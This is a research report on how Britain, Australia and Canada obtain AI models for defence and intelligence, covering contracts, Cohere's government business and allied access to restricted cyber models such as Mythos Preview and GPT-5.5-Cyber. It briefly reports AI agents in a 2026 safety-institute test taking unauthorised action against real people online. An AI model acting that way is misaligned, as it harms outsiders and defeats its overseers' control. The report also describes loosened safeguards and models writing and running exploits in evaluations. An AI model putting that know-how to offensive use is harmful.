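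Sovereign Harness builds on Cobalt, Arondite's platform for coordinating missions. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt. In November the navy agreed a separate multi-million-pound deal to deploy Arondite's software across the Commando Force, as the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) reported.

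A harness is the software that connects a model to the data, tools and people it works with. Engineers often build an application around one model, formatting requests as that model requires and refining the instructions until it gives good answers. If they later change the model, they may have to rewrite and retest every application. If the applications instead send requests in a standard form to a shared layer, which adapts them to whichever model is installed, engineers can make most of the changes in one place.

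This matters to a buyer that fears losing a supplier. When US export controls cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a foreign customer that had built its tools around either model would have had to wait or rebuild them. A customer that had already tested a second model could have carried on, perhaps with worse results. Being able to switch also helps in ordinary negotiations, because the ministry could more credibly threaten to leave if a developer raised its prices or refused to relax its usage policy.

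The Pentagon's delays in removing Anthropic's software suggest that even a very large buyer can have this problem. The delays may have been partly legal or political, but removing a model from working systems is rarely quick.

A swappable layer solves only part of this problem. The replacement must already have security approval and run on the computers available, which may be small ones near the front line. Refusal rates also differed widely between models in EdgeRunner's test, so a unit that changed models in a hurry could end up with one that refused the work. The layer also would not protect the ministry from American restrictions if every alternative were American.

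The layer can also become a new source of dependence. Companies in the scheme keep the intellectual property they create, so Arondite will own what it develops. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a comparable Google product, a gateway that sends each request to a suitable model based on cost, speed and accuracy. A ministry that used it could change models easily but would still need Google's platform.

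Doubleword, the other company to win an award that day, could help reduce the dependence on American developers. It will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on infrastructure in Britain. A developer cannot take back weights that the government has copied. British engineers could also alter such a model, although a licence might restrict what they do with it.

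The Cabinet Office presented Doubleword's project as an example of the scheme's value outside defence. The project mainly aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, and Doubleword had already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. There is no indication that Doubleword's models will run under Arondite's harness, but the two would fit together well, because an open-weight model that the state hosts itself is the natural fallback when a commercial supplier withdraws.

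Both awards come from a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. They total £5.1 million, less than 1% of the combined value of the ministry's contracts with Google and Palantir. A second round opens on 7 December, according to Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*. The first two awards pay for research and development, and it will take time to learn whether forces can change models in the field.

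### What the ministry tracks

Officials can also use AI for everyday work such as drafting, and a large procurement contract may reveal little about this use. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information, according to the results of a freedom of information request reported on 13 November (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

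The finding covers only policy documents, and the ministry may keep much better records of the AI in its weapons or intelligence systems. Still, drafting and summarising are the tasks that general-purpose models do most readily. If officials discovered that a model had been making a particular kind of error, they would have no central list of the policy documents to check.

In June 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that the ministry used AI tools to help intelligence analysts. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025), he said that assessments that include AI analysis must meet the same standards of objectivity, rigour and auditability as any others. The ministry was therefore using some form of AI in intelligence work before it announced the Google contract. Army Technology reported that the ministry had also used AI in 2024 to help analyse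 more than 8,000 responses, totalling over 2.2 million words, to its Strategic Defence Review.

Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The freedom of information finding gives this argument some support, but only indirectly, because it concerns a policy paper rather than a decision to use force.

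Freedom of information requests are one of the few ways for outsiders to check what AI the ministries have bought. The Ministry of Defence (2025) paused publishing its responses on GOV.UK while it waited for a new publishing system, but kept replying to requesters. Without published responses, researchers cannot easily see what others have learned and may have to repeat their requests.

### Australia's secret networks

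The Australian Department of Defence (2025) has also turned to Google for an air-gapped cloud, announcing on 19 December 2025 that it had signed a multi-year deed of standing offer with Google Australia. Such a deed sets the terms for placing orders, so it does not necessarily commit the department to spending a particular sum. The announcement included no value. The department said cloud computing, AI and edge computing, which puts computers close to where forces operate, would make its operations faster and smarter. It declined to comment further and said all specific details would remain "strictly confidential".

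The department did identify the two projects the cloud will support, DEF 2222 and JP 9111. Both belong to the Defence Secret Environment programme, according to iTnews' *Defence to consume air-gapped Google Cloud services*. A tender document cited by iTnews describes the environment as Defence's "sovereign operational level warfighting network". JP 9111 is meant to provide a shared command and control system for planning and carrying out operations, whether Australia acts alone, leads a coalition or joins a wider Five Eyes force.

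A frontier model on this network could therefore be close to military operations, but it is not known whether the network has one. Google's standard terms would allow Gemini only if Google operated the site. The department did not say who would operate it, whereas British officials mentioned a dedicated Google team.

Most of the other public comment has come from industry. In Defence Connect's *Australia marks major milestone in operational and intelligence data*, Christopher Rule of GME, an Australian maker of security technology, said the new cloud "explicitly supports AI-enabled operations". He also expected the department to require a guarantee that its data would stay under Australian control. GME hopes to supply equipment for such networks, and Rule was describing what he expected, not the terms of the deed.

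Google is unlikely to be the only supplier to Australia's defence department. In a notice on AusTender, the government's procurement website, the department set out plans for Secret-level cloud services hosted in Australia and supplied by several vendors. The home affairs and foreign affairs departments were also interested. The defence department also agreed a five-year cloud deal with Microsoft worth A$495 million, according to a July 2025 headline carried by BeBeez. iTnews reported that Microsoft would "co-invest" in the department's move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

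Amazon is building a top-secret cloud for Australia's defence and intelligence agencies under a partnership the government announced in 2024. Any of these clouds could give agencies access to a frontier model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock. But companies do not always offer the same models in their classified clouds as they sell to the public, and an agency that has bought computing and storage may not have ordered a model.

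The Australian Signals Directorate has bought directly from Google. Stoago's *What does Google Australia Pty Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, a compilation of contract records, lists two of its contracts, worth about A$1.4 million and A$223,000. Both are titled "ICT products and services", which is too broad to show what was bought. Defence's own entries include an "Incubation Platform" for A$700,000, a similarly vague title. Google won all 37 listed government contracts through limited tenders, in which an agency approaches suppliers of its choice instead of holding an open competition.

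### What procurement records leave out

Secrecy is only one reason a model's name is hard to find. Governments have a motive not to disclose which model runs on a classified network, since an adversary that knew could study the public version for weaknesses. Confidentiality can also hide the price, the number of users and the work they do.

But even an open notice usually describes a purchase only by category. The Ministry of Defence filed the Palantir contract under software packages and information systems. A separate agreement with Mind Foundry, a British AI company, lets any part of the ministry buy AI, software, data products and technical services up to a total of £19.9 million, according to Stotles' *Mind Foundry Enterprise Agreement (UK5) Transparency Notice*. These notices identify the supplier and how much the ministry may spend, but not which models it will use.

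Notices like these are good evidence that a contract exists, and sometimes of why the buyer avoided a competition, but they contain little information about how a government variant differs from the commercial model. A developer might retrain a model, loosen its filters or grant an exception to its usage policy without any change to the supplier, price or dates in a notice. Software such as Sovereign Harness could make the notices even less informative, because a unit could switch models without buying a new system.

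A redacted contract, a parliamentary answer or an announcement by the developer would be more useful. Google named its Singaporean customers in such an announcement. For the British cloud, it would help most to know whether Google operates the site, whether Gemini is installed and whether anyone has changed its safety filters.

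## What does Cohere supply to Canadian defence and intelligence?

Cohere has sold its technology to the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, and is working with the defence contractor Thales on ship maintenance for the Royal Canadian Navy. Three other federal contracts, worth about C$2.7 million in total, are for software licences, mostly or entirely for office work. Cohere is the only one of the four developers based outside the United States, and its contract with CSE suggests that an ally can get a model for security work without going through the US government. But it is not known whether Cohere altered a model for CSE, and the company relies heavily on American chips, computing and customers.

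### The intelligence contract

Canadian officials wrote in a briefing note dated 1 October 2024 that CSE had a contract for Cohere's technology and that the company's models can run "at client premises, air gapped from the original model". They prepared the note for Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, before he met Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez. The contract became public in June 2025, when The Logic, a Canadian business news site, published the note's contents in Hemmadi's *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* (2025), after obtaining the note under access to information law.

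The government redacted parts of the note, and the rest contained no further details of the work. Hemmadi reported no price, dates or model name. CSE said it does not comment on its contracts, citing national security, and Cohere also declined to comment.

The note does not establish that CSE runs a Cohere model on an air-gapped system, because the officials were describing what the models can do. CSE probably does run one this way, because a signals intelligence agency would be reluctant to send intercepted messages to a supplier's cloud. The phrase "from the original model" also implies that the client gets its own copy. If that copy has no connection to Cohere, the company cannot monitor how the agency uses it or switch it off remotely.

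The contract is older than both of Cohere's memoranda with Canada, so it did not result from either. Lobbying records show that Cohere executives were in touch with Samantha McDonald, a deputy chief of CSE, in July and August 2024. They may have been selling to the agency or discussing a contract it had already signed.

CSE has many uses for a language model. AI already helps its linguists translate foreign signals from hundreds of languages into English and French, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, and its data scientists have built a tool that detects previously unseen malware on government networks. The agency traditionally built such tools itself but now uses more commercial products. Its legal mandate also includes offensive cyber operations, though no public information connects Cohere to them.

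### What tuning a model involves

The best evidence that Cohere alters models for security customers comes from David Ferris, a former Canadian infantry officer who runs the company's public sector business. He testified to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025 that Cohere could train specialised models on material such as technical documents or intelligence reports. He added, "We have done this in the commercial and national security space" (Ferris, 2025, *Written Testimony of Dave Ferris*).

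Work of this kind usually starts with a general model that is small enough to run on the customer's computers. Ferris argued that a carefully tuned model with around 7 billion parameters often serves defence users better than one with hundreds of billions. Engineers then train the model further on the customer's documents, which teaches it the agency's abbreviations, code names and report formats. They may also give it examples of the work, such as a transcript paired with an analyst-approved summary. Finally, they test it on the customer's tasks. Ferris recommended this because developers often game public benchmarks, which also tend to be a poor guide to real use.

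Tuning is most likely to reduce refusals if the examples include helpful answers to requests that the ordinary model would decline. An agency might well want this from Cohere, whose public Command R+ model refused most of the questions in EdgeRunner's test. But when Ferris described the benefits of tuning to the Senate, he spoke of a model that fits the customer's vocabulary, threats and security constraints.

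When a senator asked how much control humans should keep over automated weapons, Ferris replied that Cohere would work with customers from the start, including on "how those guardrails are put in place", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-107*. This suggests that customers have some say over guardrails, though Ferris was discussing where a person should be involved in a military decision, not what the model will answer.

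Ferris also told the senators that the developer should have no access to a customer's data when a model runs on the customer's own systems. This is hard to reconcile with training a model on secret reports, unless Cohere's staff work inside the customer's facility or the customer does the training itself. Cohere seems to be recruiting people who could do such work. A job posting for its public sector team required Canadian citizenship and preferred top-secret clearance, according to *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI* (Hemmadi, 2025).

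CSE is an obvious candidate for the customer Ferris had in mind, though he named no client or country. CSE was a Cohere client before he testified, and he referred to the company's work with "high security cyber defense government clients", which fits an agency that protects federal networks. But Cohere works with several allied governments, and "the national security space" could also include a private defence contractor. Ferris was also trying to win Pentagon business, so he had reason to describe his company's experience generously.

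CSE could also have bought the standard model. According to the briefing note, developers can take Cohere's models and "build products with them securely within their data environment", which requires no retraining. CSE has its own data scientists and supercomputers, so it might then have tuned the model without Cohere's help, if the contract allowed it. Canada could plausibly have a Cohere model tuned for intelligence work, but there is no direct evidence of one, let alone one that refuses fewer requests.

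### Office software

The government has published more about its civilian contracts with Cohere. The table shows three, all for one year.

| Start | Department using the software | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Shared Services Canada | C$339,000 | Command A, for the CANChat assistant |
| 13 March 2026 | Shared Services Canada | C$1,356,000 | Software licence, product not named |
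| 31 March 2026 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$965,790 | North, a platform for AI agents |

Shared Services Canada runs the federal government's computer systems. Its first contract with Cohere, recorded in its *Contract Details*, pays for one running copy of Command A, the company's flagship model at the time. Civil servants use the model through CANChat, an in-house chatbot, to draft emails and memos, do research and analyse data. *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that about 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up for CANChat by February 2026, and Shared Services Canada planned to offer it to the whole public service.

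Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* also lists the second contract, with only a generic description of application software, but its value is exactly four times that of the first. A spokesperson had told The Logic that the department pays a flat fee per copy and might need more copies as users joined, so the second contract may well be for four more copies of Command A.

The third contract is for North, which lets staff set up AI agents for repetitive tasks. PSPC's *PR22111*, a notice from the federal procurement department, gives the value and dates. *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that up to 1,400 of the innovation department's 5,900 employees will use North for searching, summarising, drafting and similar work. If all 1,400 use it, the price is about C$690 per person for the year.

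Officials awarded all three contracts without a competition, citing Cohere's exclusive rights to its software. Almost every developer of a commercial model holds such rights. They explain why only Cohere could sell the government Command A or North, but not why officials chose those products over a competitor's.

There is no sign that Cohere altered Command A for CANChat. CANChat does include one tuned model, a version of Meta's Llama that Shared Services recommends for professional correspondence. Evidently, a government can have a model adapted to its work without wanting it to do anything a commercial model would refuse.

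These published contracts cover only part of Cohere's government business. The Logic described the CANChat deal as the company's first public federal contract, even though CSE had bought its technology more than a year earlier. It is unclear whether the CSE contract is worth more than the other three combined or much less.

### Military work through contractors

Cohere's known work for the Canadian Armed Forces goes through larger defence companies. The most advanced project is with Thales Canada, a French-owned company that maintains more than 100 of the navy's vessels, from Arctic patrol ships to tugboats. In December 2025, Thales agreed to use Cohere's AI agents in this work. One of Thales's maintenance contracts was initially worth C$800 million and could grow to C$5.2 billion, according to BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push*. That money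 goes to Thales, which did not disclose what it pays Cohere.

Cohere and Thales described the deal differently. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the system would "analyze complex naval environments in real time" and deliver intelligence at operational speed. A Thales spokesperson talked about making fleet support more efficient.

The work announced so far is closer to the Thales description. In October 2026 Thales announced a new task order under its contract to support the navy's Arctic patrol ships and supply ships. The two companies will use AI agents to automate some maintenance and logistics tasks under human oversight. Zhang said the agents could operate in "disconnected environments", which would be useful on a ship at sea. The customer is the navy, but the tasks resemble those of a large civilian shipping company, and an ordinary commercial model would have little reason to refuse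 them. Thales said such agents could later help with operational planning, where refusals might matter more.

In May 2026 Cohere signed an agreement with Calian, an Ottawa company that provides military training, to "evaluate and integrate" North in defence settings. Calian (2026) says the possible uses include mission planning, decision support and training for the Canadian military and allied forces. These uses are closer to combat than ship maintenance is, but the companies named no military customer and gave no value for the agreement. The agreement suggests that Cohere hopes to sell North for these uses, but it is weaker evidence that the armed forces already use it.

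Cohere also has agreements with companies trying to sell equipment to Canada. It joined the German shipbuilder TKMS, which was competing to supply up to 12 submarines, to work on information management, decision-making and training (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere joins TKMS bid to sell Canada submarine fleet*). It signed a similar deal with TKMS's South Korean rival, Hanwha. It also agreed to work with Sweden's Saab on tools that could help process information in flight aboard GlobalEye, a surveillance aircraft (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere to work with Saab on AI for military aircraft*).

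Canadian procurement policy helps explain why so many defence companies want to work with Cohere. A company that wins a large defence contract must do business in Canada worth as much as the contract. Thales still owed about C$21.3 million of such business in late 2025 and planned to count its deal with Cohere towards that amount. These companies therefore have a reason to choose Cohere apart from the quality of its models, so the number of partnerships is a weak measure of military demand.

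### Canadian money and American suppliers

Ottawa has committed far more to subsidising Cohere than to buying from it. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised a subsidy of up to C$240 million, about 90 times the value of the three published contracts. It supports a C$725 million project to give Cohere more computing capacity inside Canada. Cohere is buying that capacity from a data centre built by CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, so a good deal of the money goes to a US supplier.

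A larger commitment followed on 29 October 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion. The government will pay in stages and check the company's progress against its commitments, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere must stay incorporated in Canada, keep a headquarters there and invest at least C$1.7 billion in computing infrastructure in the country by 2030. These conditions make it harder for a foreign buyer to move the company abroad.

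The federal money is part of a funding round that could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). The other investors include the Canadian telecoms company Bell, Germany's Schwarz Group and the American chipmaker Nvidia. Cohere's earlier backers included the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Salesforce, Oracle and Cisco, along with several Canadian pension and investment funds. Owning shares does not by itself let these companies decide whom Cohere sells to, and the federal stake gives Canada some influence to counter theirs.

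Cohere's ownership is also becoming more European. In April 2026 it announced plans to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The two signed a merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). By October Cohere listed Toronto, San Francisco and Germany as its headquarters. A German base could make the company less dependent on the American market, but it would also give a second government an interest in what it does.

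Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. A copy of Command A runs on two Nvidia processors, and Cohere needs many more to train new models. Ferris told the Senate that Cohere's models can run on different makes of chip, which protects customers against problems at one manufacturer. This flexibility offers less protection against the US government, because Nvidia's main competitor, AMD, is also American.

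### Cohere's business with the US military

Cohere is also trying to sell to American agencies, although a Canadian supplier might seem independent of them. In June 2025 it agreed to offer its models to the Pentagon and allied governments through Second Front, an American company that helps software firms meet government security requirements (Second Front, 2025). In May 2026 Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, a US security approval for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data, which made its models available to federal agencies. Second Front (2026) advertised that Cohere could tailor the models for "civilian, defense, and national-security missions".

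Cohere and Second Front have extended their partnership beyond the United States. In July they announced that they had installed North in the United Arab Emirates, on a portable data centre made by Armada (Second Front, 2026). A foreign customer of Cohere may therefore still depend on an American company to install the software.

The reported link with Palantir is much less certain. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Cohere was working with Palantir to deploy its models. The report relied on a video, since removed, in which a Cohere engineer reportedly discussed deployments with a Palantir customer. TechRadar and The Logic also mentioned a link in 2025. Cohere has since told BetaKit that it is not partnered or working with Palantir, and its co-founder Nick Frosst said the companies had no commercial relationship. Without the video, it is hard to know what the engineer was describing.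 Cohere's business through Second Front is better evidence of its ties to the US military.

### Is Cohere an independent channel?

The main argument for Cohere is that CSE could run a copy of the model on its own air-gapped computers, where it would keep working whatever happens between Ottawa and Washington. Anthropic was able to switch off two models in June 2026 because customers reached them through services it controlled. Canada could also arrange the whole purchase at home, with a Canadian company, cleared Canadian staff and a contract under Canadian law, which none of the other three developers can offer.

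The case against is stronger for updating the model. An installed copy does not improve on its own, and a model that is adequate for translation today may look poor in two years. Cohere would need American chips to train a replacement, and CSE might need them to run it. Cohere's US business gives it another reason to avoid a dispute with Washington, even one in which American law did not directly apply. There is no evidence that US officials have pressed Cohere over a Canadian contract, but larger sales to the Pentagon would give the company more to lose.

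The capability of Cohere's models is another problem. When the Canadian government announced the federal stake, it said the money would let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", which implies that the existing ones need improvement. Cohere designed Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, to run on little hardware. This suits a secure site with limited computing power, but larger models tend to do better on the hardest tasks. Shared Services recommends Cohere's model for generating text and running agents, partly because it works well in English and French, but recommends OpenAI's GPT-5 for problems with several steps.

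Canadian officials deal with American developers as well as Cohere. CANChat users can choose GPT-5, Google's Gemini or Llama instead of Cohere's Command A, many civil servants also have Microsoft Copilot, and the minister for AI has discussed Mythos with Anthropic's leadership. Using several suppliers makes sense for office work, where staff can switch models between tasks, but it is harder to arrange on a classified network.

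Much less is known about what the Department of National Defence buys. It is not the buyer in any of the three published Cohere contracts, and the navy gets Cohere's software through Thales. The department may have its own agreements with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or get their models through other suppliers. Cohere's contracts show that Canada has a domestic supplier for some security work, but not how much of that work Cohere does or whether the department also uses other developers' models.

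## Which allied security agencies have direct access to restricted cyber models?

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) have direct access to American AI models that the general public cannot use. CSE has access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Britain got access to that model earlier, but the only British body that has publicly described working with it is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and does not defend networks.

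Australia and Canada also have partnerships with OpenAI under Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified defenders models with looser safeguards. OpenAI did not name the participating agencies or the model versions they would use when it announced the partnerships.

### What AISI receives as a tester

AISI often gets models before the public does. For cyber tests, developers also let AISI, as a "trusted testing partner", switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI published the report after AI agents in a July 2026 test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. The models in that test included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI said they were not commercially available in the form it had tested.

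Switching off classifiers does not change a model's weights. AISI explained that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people, partly because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. The models evidently still had this training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. AISI had models with loosened filters, but there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI had retrained them to refuse less. Developers may give AISI retrained versions for other tests.

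Operational agencies need longer access to a model than testers do. AISI mostly runs models against simulated networks, measures how far they get and reports the results, so it can give up access when the tests end. A cyber defence agency uses a model to check software that its government depends on. It has to keep checking as the software changes, and would lose part of its defence if it lost access.

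The difference may narrow because AISI plans to track how well AI finds flaws in real-world systems, which is much closer to a defender's work. Its results also reach operational agencies. AISI and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre have written advice for cyber defenders together.

Australia's AI Safety Institute started much later and was still being set up in May 2026, when Australia and Britain announced a memorandum on AI safety and security. The two governments agreed to share information about AI capabilities and risks, carry out joint research and support an international network of similar institutes, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The overview contains no commitment to share models. Australia can learn from AISI how a model behaves, but AISI presumably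 could not pass on a model without the developer's permission.

Four months later, Australian officials still wanted better access for testing. Abigail Bradshaw, ASD's director-general, told a parliamentary inquiry that her agency learned about abnormal behaviour by AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". She suggested that Australia could force AI companies to let the government test their newest models early, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Her suggestion implies that Australia probably did not already have an arrangement like AISI's.

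Canada has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, but it is unclear which models, if any, developers give it before release.

### How capable is Mythos Preview?

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are the best independent evidence of what the allied agencies later received. Some were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

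Each exercise tests a specific skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

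In each attempt, the model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger computing budget could probably get further.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack the industrial ones. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, tested by AISI in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

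This progress was faster than AISI had expected. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), though two models are too few to tell a new trend from a one-time jump.

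AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no human defenders and lacked common security software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

ASD had to rely on these results at first. On 30 April, before Australia had access, it published guidance summarising AISI's findings for Australian organisations (ASD, 2026). ASD stressed that Mythos Preview was the first model to combine individual tasks into a complete intrusion without help, although it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves.

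Other models may be almost as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public, matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. ASD noted that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws. An agency without the model could therefore still do much of the same defensive work, though perhaps more slowly. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos Preview had found 271 of the vulnerabilities it fixed in a single release, about ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted efforts.

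### Project Glasswing reaches Australia and Canada

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations, most of them American companies, got access at first. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that broadly outperforms Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had not built it for defence or intelligence agencies, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

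As an important interim safeguard, Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it trusted. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model with these capabilities.

Only the American and British governments had the model during the first eight weeks, according to Information Age. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was testing it even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. AISI's tests account for at least part of the British access. The National Cyber Security Centre, which would have had obvious uses for the model, may also have had access, but there is no public confirmation.

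Australia had to wait for access to the model, which Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies on in April but did not give them. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report on Australia's access to AI, Merchant (2026) treats the delay as a warning that the country can no longer assume it will get the most capable models when the United States does. Merchant argues that if attackers obtained capabilities similar to the restricted model's, no lesser model would be good enough to fix vulnerabilities. ASD's point about cheap open-weight models suggests this is too strong, at least for finding individual flaws. But Merchant's argument about timing still holds, because even a short delay could matter when attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws.

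On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many were in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic prepared the expansion in "close collaboration" with several groups, including the US government, but did not say whether American officials had approved individual members.

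Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that ASD welcomed the decision to include "the Australian government and other Australian private companies". That wording did not specify which part of the government would use the model. In September, Bradshaw told the parliamentary inquiry that ASD itself had access to "the most advanced frontier models available". She was not quoted naming Mythos, but few other models would fit that description.

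Canada's confirmation was more specific. On 2 June, AI minister Evan Solomon said the government had joined Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). In a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, he said it would help defenders understand vulnerabilities, test systems responsibly and strengthen protections for government services and critical infrastructure, but he did not mention intelligence work.

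Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the other countries in the expansion. If the list is right, organisations in every Five Eyes country had access by June, though the one in New Zealand could be a company rather than a government agency. Information Age reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were also due to get the model. Five Eyes membership was therefore not a condition of access, though it may have helped the British get access early.

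Anthropic listed several defensive uses for the model, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing patches, detecting threats and rewriting old software in safer programming languages. A cyber defence agency might want to do all of these. But neither Australia nor Canada announced which systems it would examine or how many staff would use the model, so it is hard to judge how much either country's agency has gained.

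### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI has made its cyber models available to more people than Anthropic has, but with safeguards that vary by user. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work. By May it had a newer model and three levels of access, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Version | How it differs from the public model | Intended work |
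|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | It is the public model, with standard safeguards | General tasks, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | The filters refuse less when verified defenders use it | Reviewing code, analysing malware, assessing flaws and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI trained it to be more permissive, and checks users more strictly | Penetration testing, simulated attacks and controlled tests of exploits |

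OpenAI illustrated the differences with a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. It asked the first two versions to write a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation as a possible security risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a program to check websites for the flaw. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

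OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to identify likely targets, attempt the exploit and collect the results. In the demonstration, it broke into a local test server.

Even with Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 is meant to block attempts to steal passwords, hide from defenders, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. A signals intelligence agency might do any of these things to a foreign target. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses fewer requests, but OpenAI relies more on stronger identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse.

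The two restricted tiers are Trusted Access, which loosens the filters around GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained differently. GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore closer to a government variant, although OpenAI made it for approved defenders, including companies.

At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable, but the full version, released on 22 June, widened the capability gap. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Its lead was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, at 85.6% to 81.8%. An agency with only the second tier would therefore miss out on some capability as well as some permissiveness.

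### Which tier do the allies have?

In April 2026, OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes members so that they could be "vetted and signed up" for GPT-5.4-Cyber, Axios reported. An unnamed source told Axios that US government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. If allied governments did too, their agencies would need OpenAI's approval but not necessarily the US government's.

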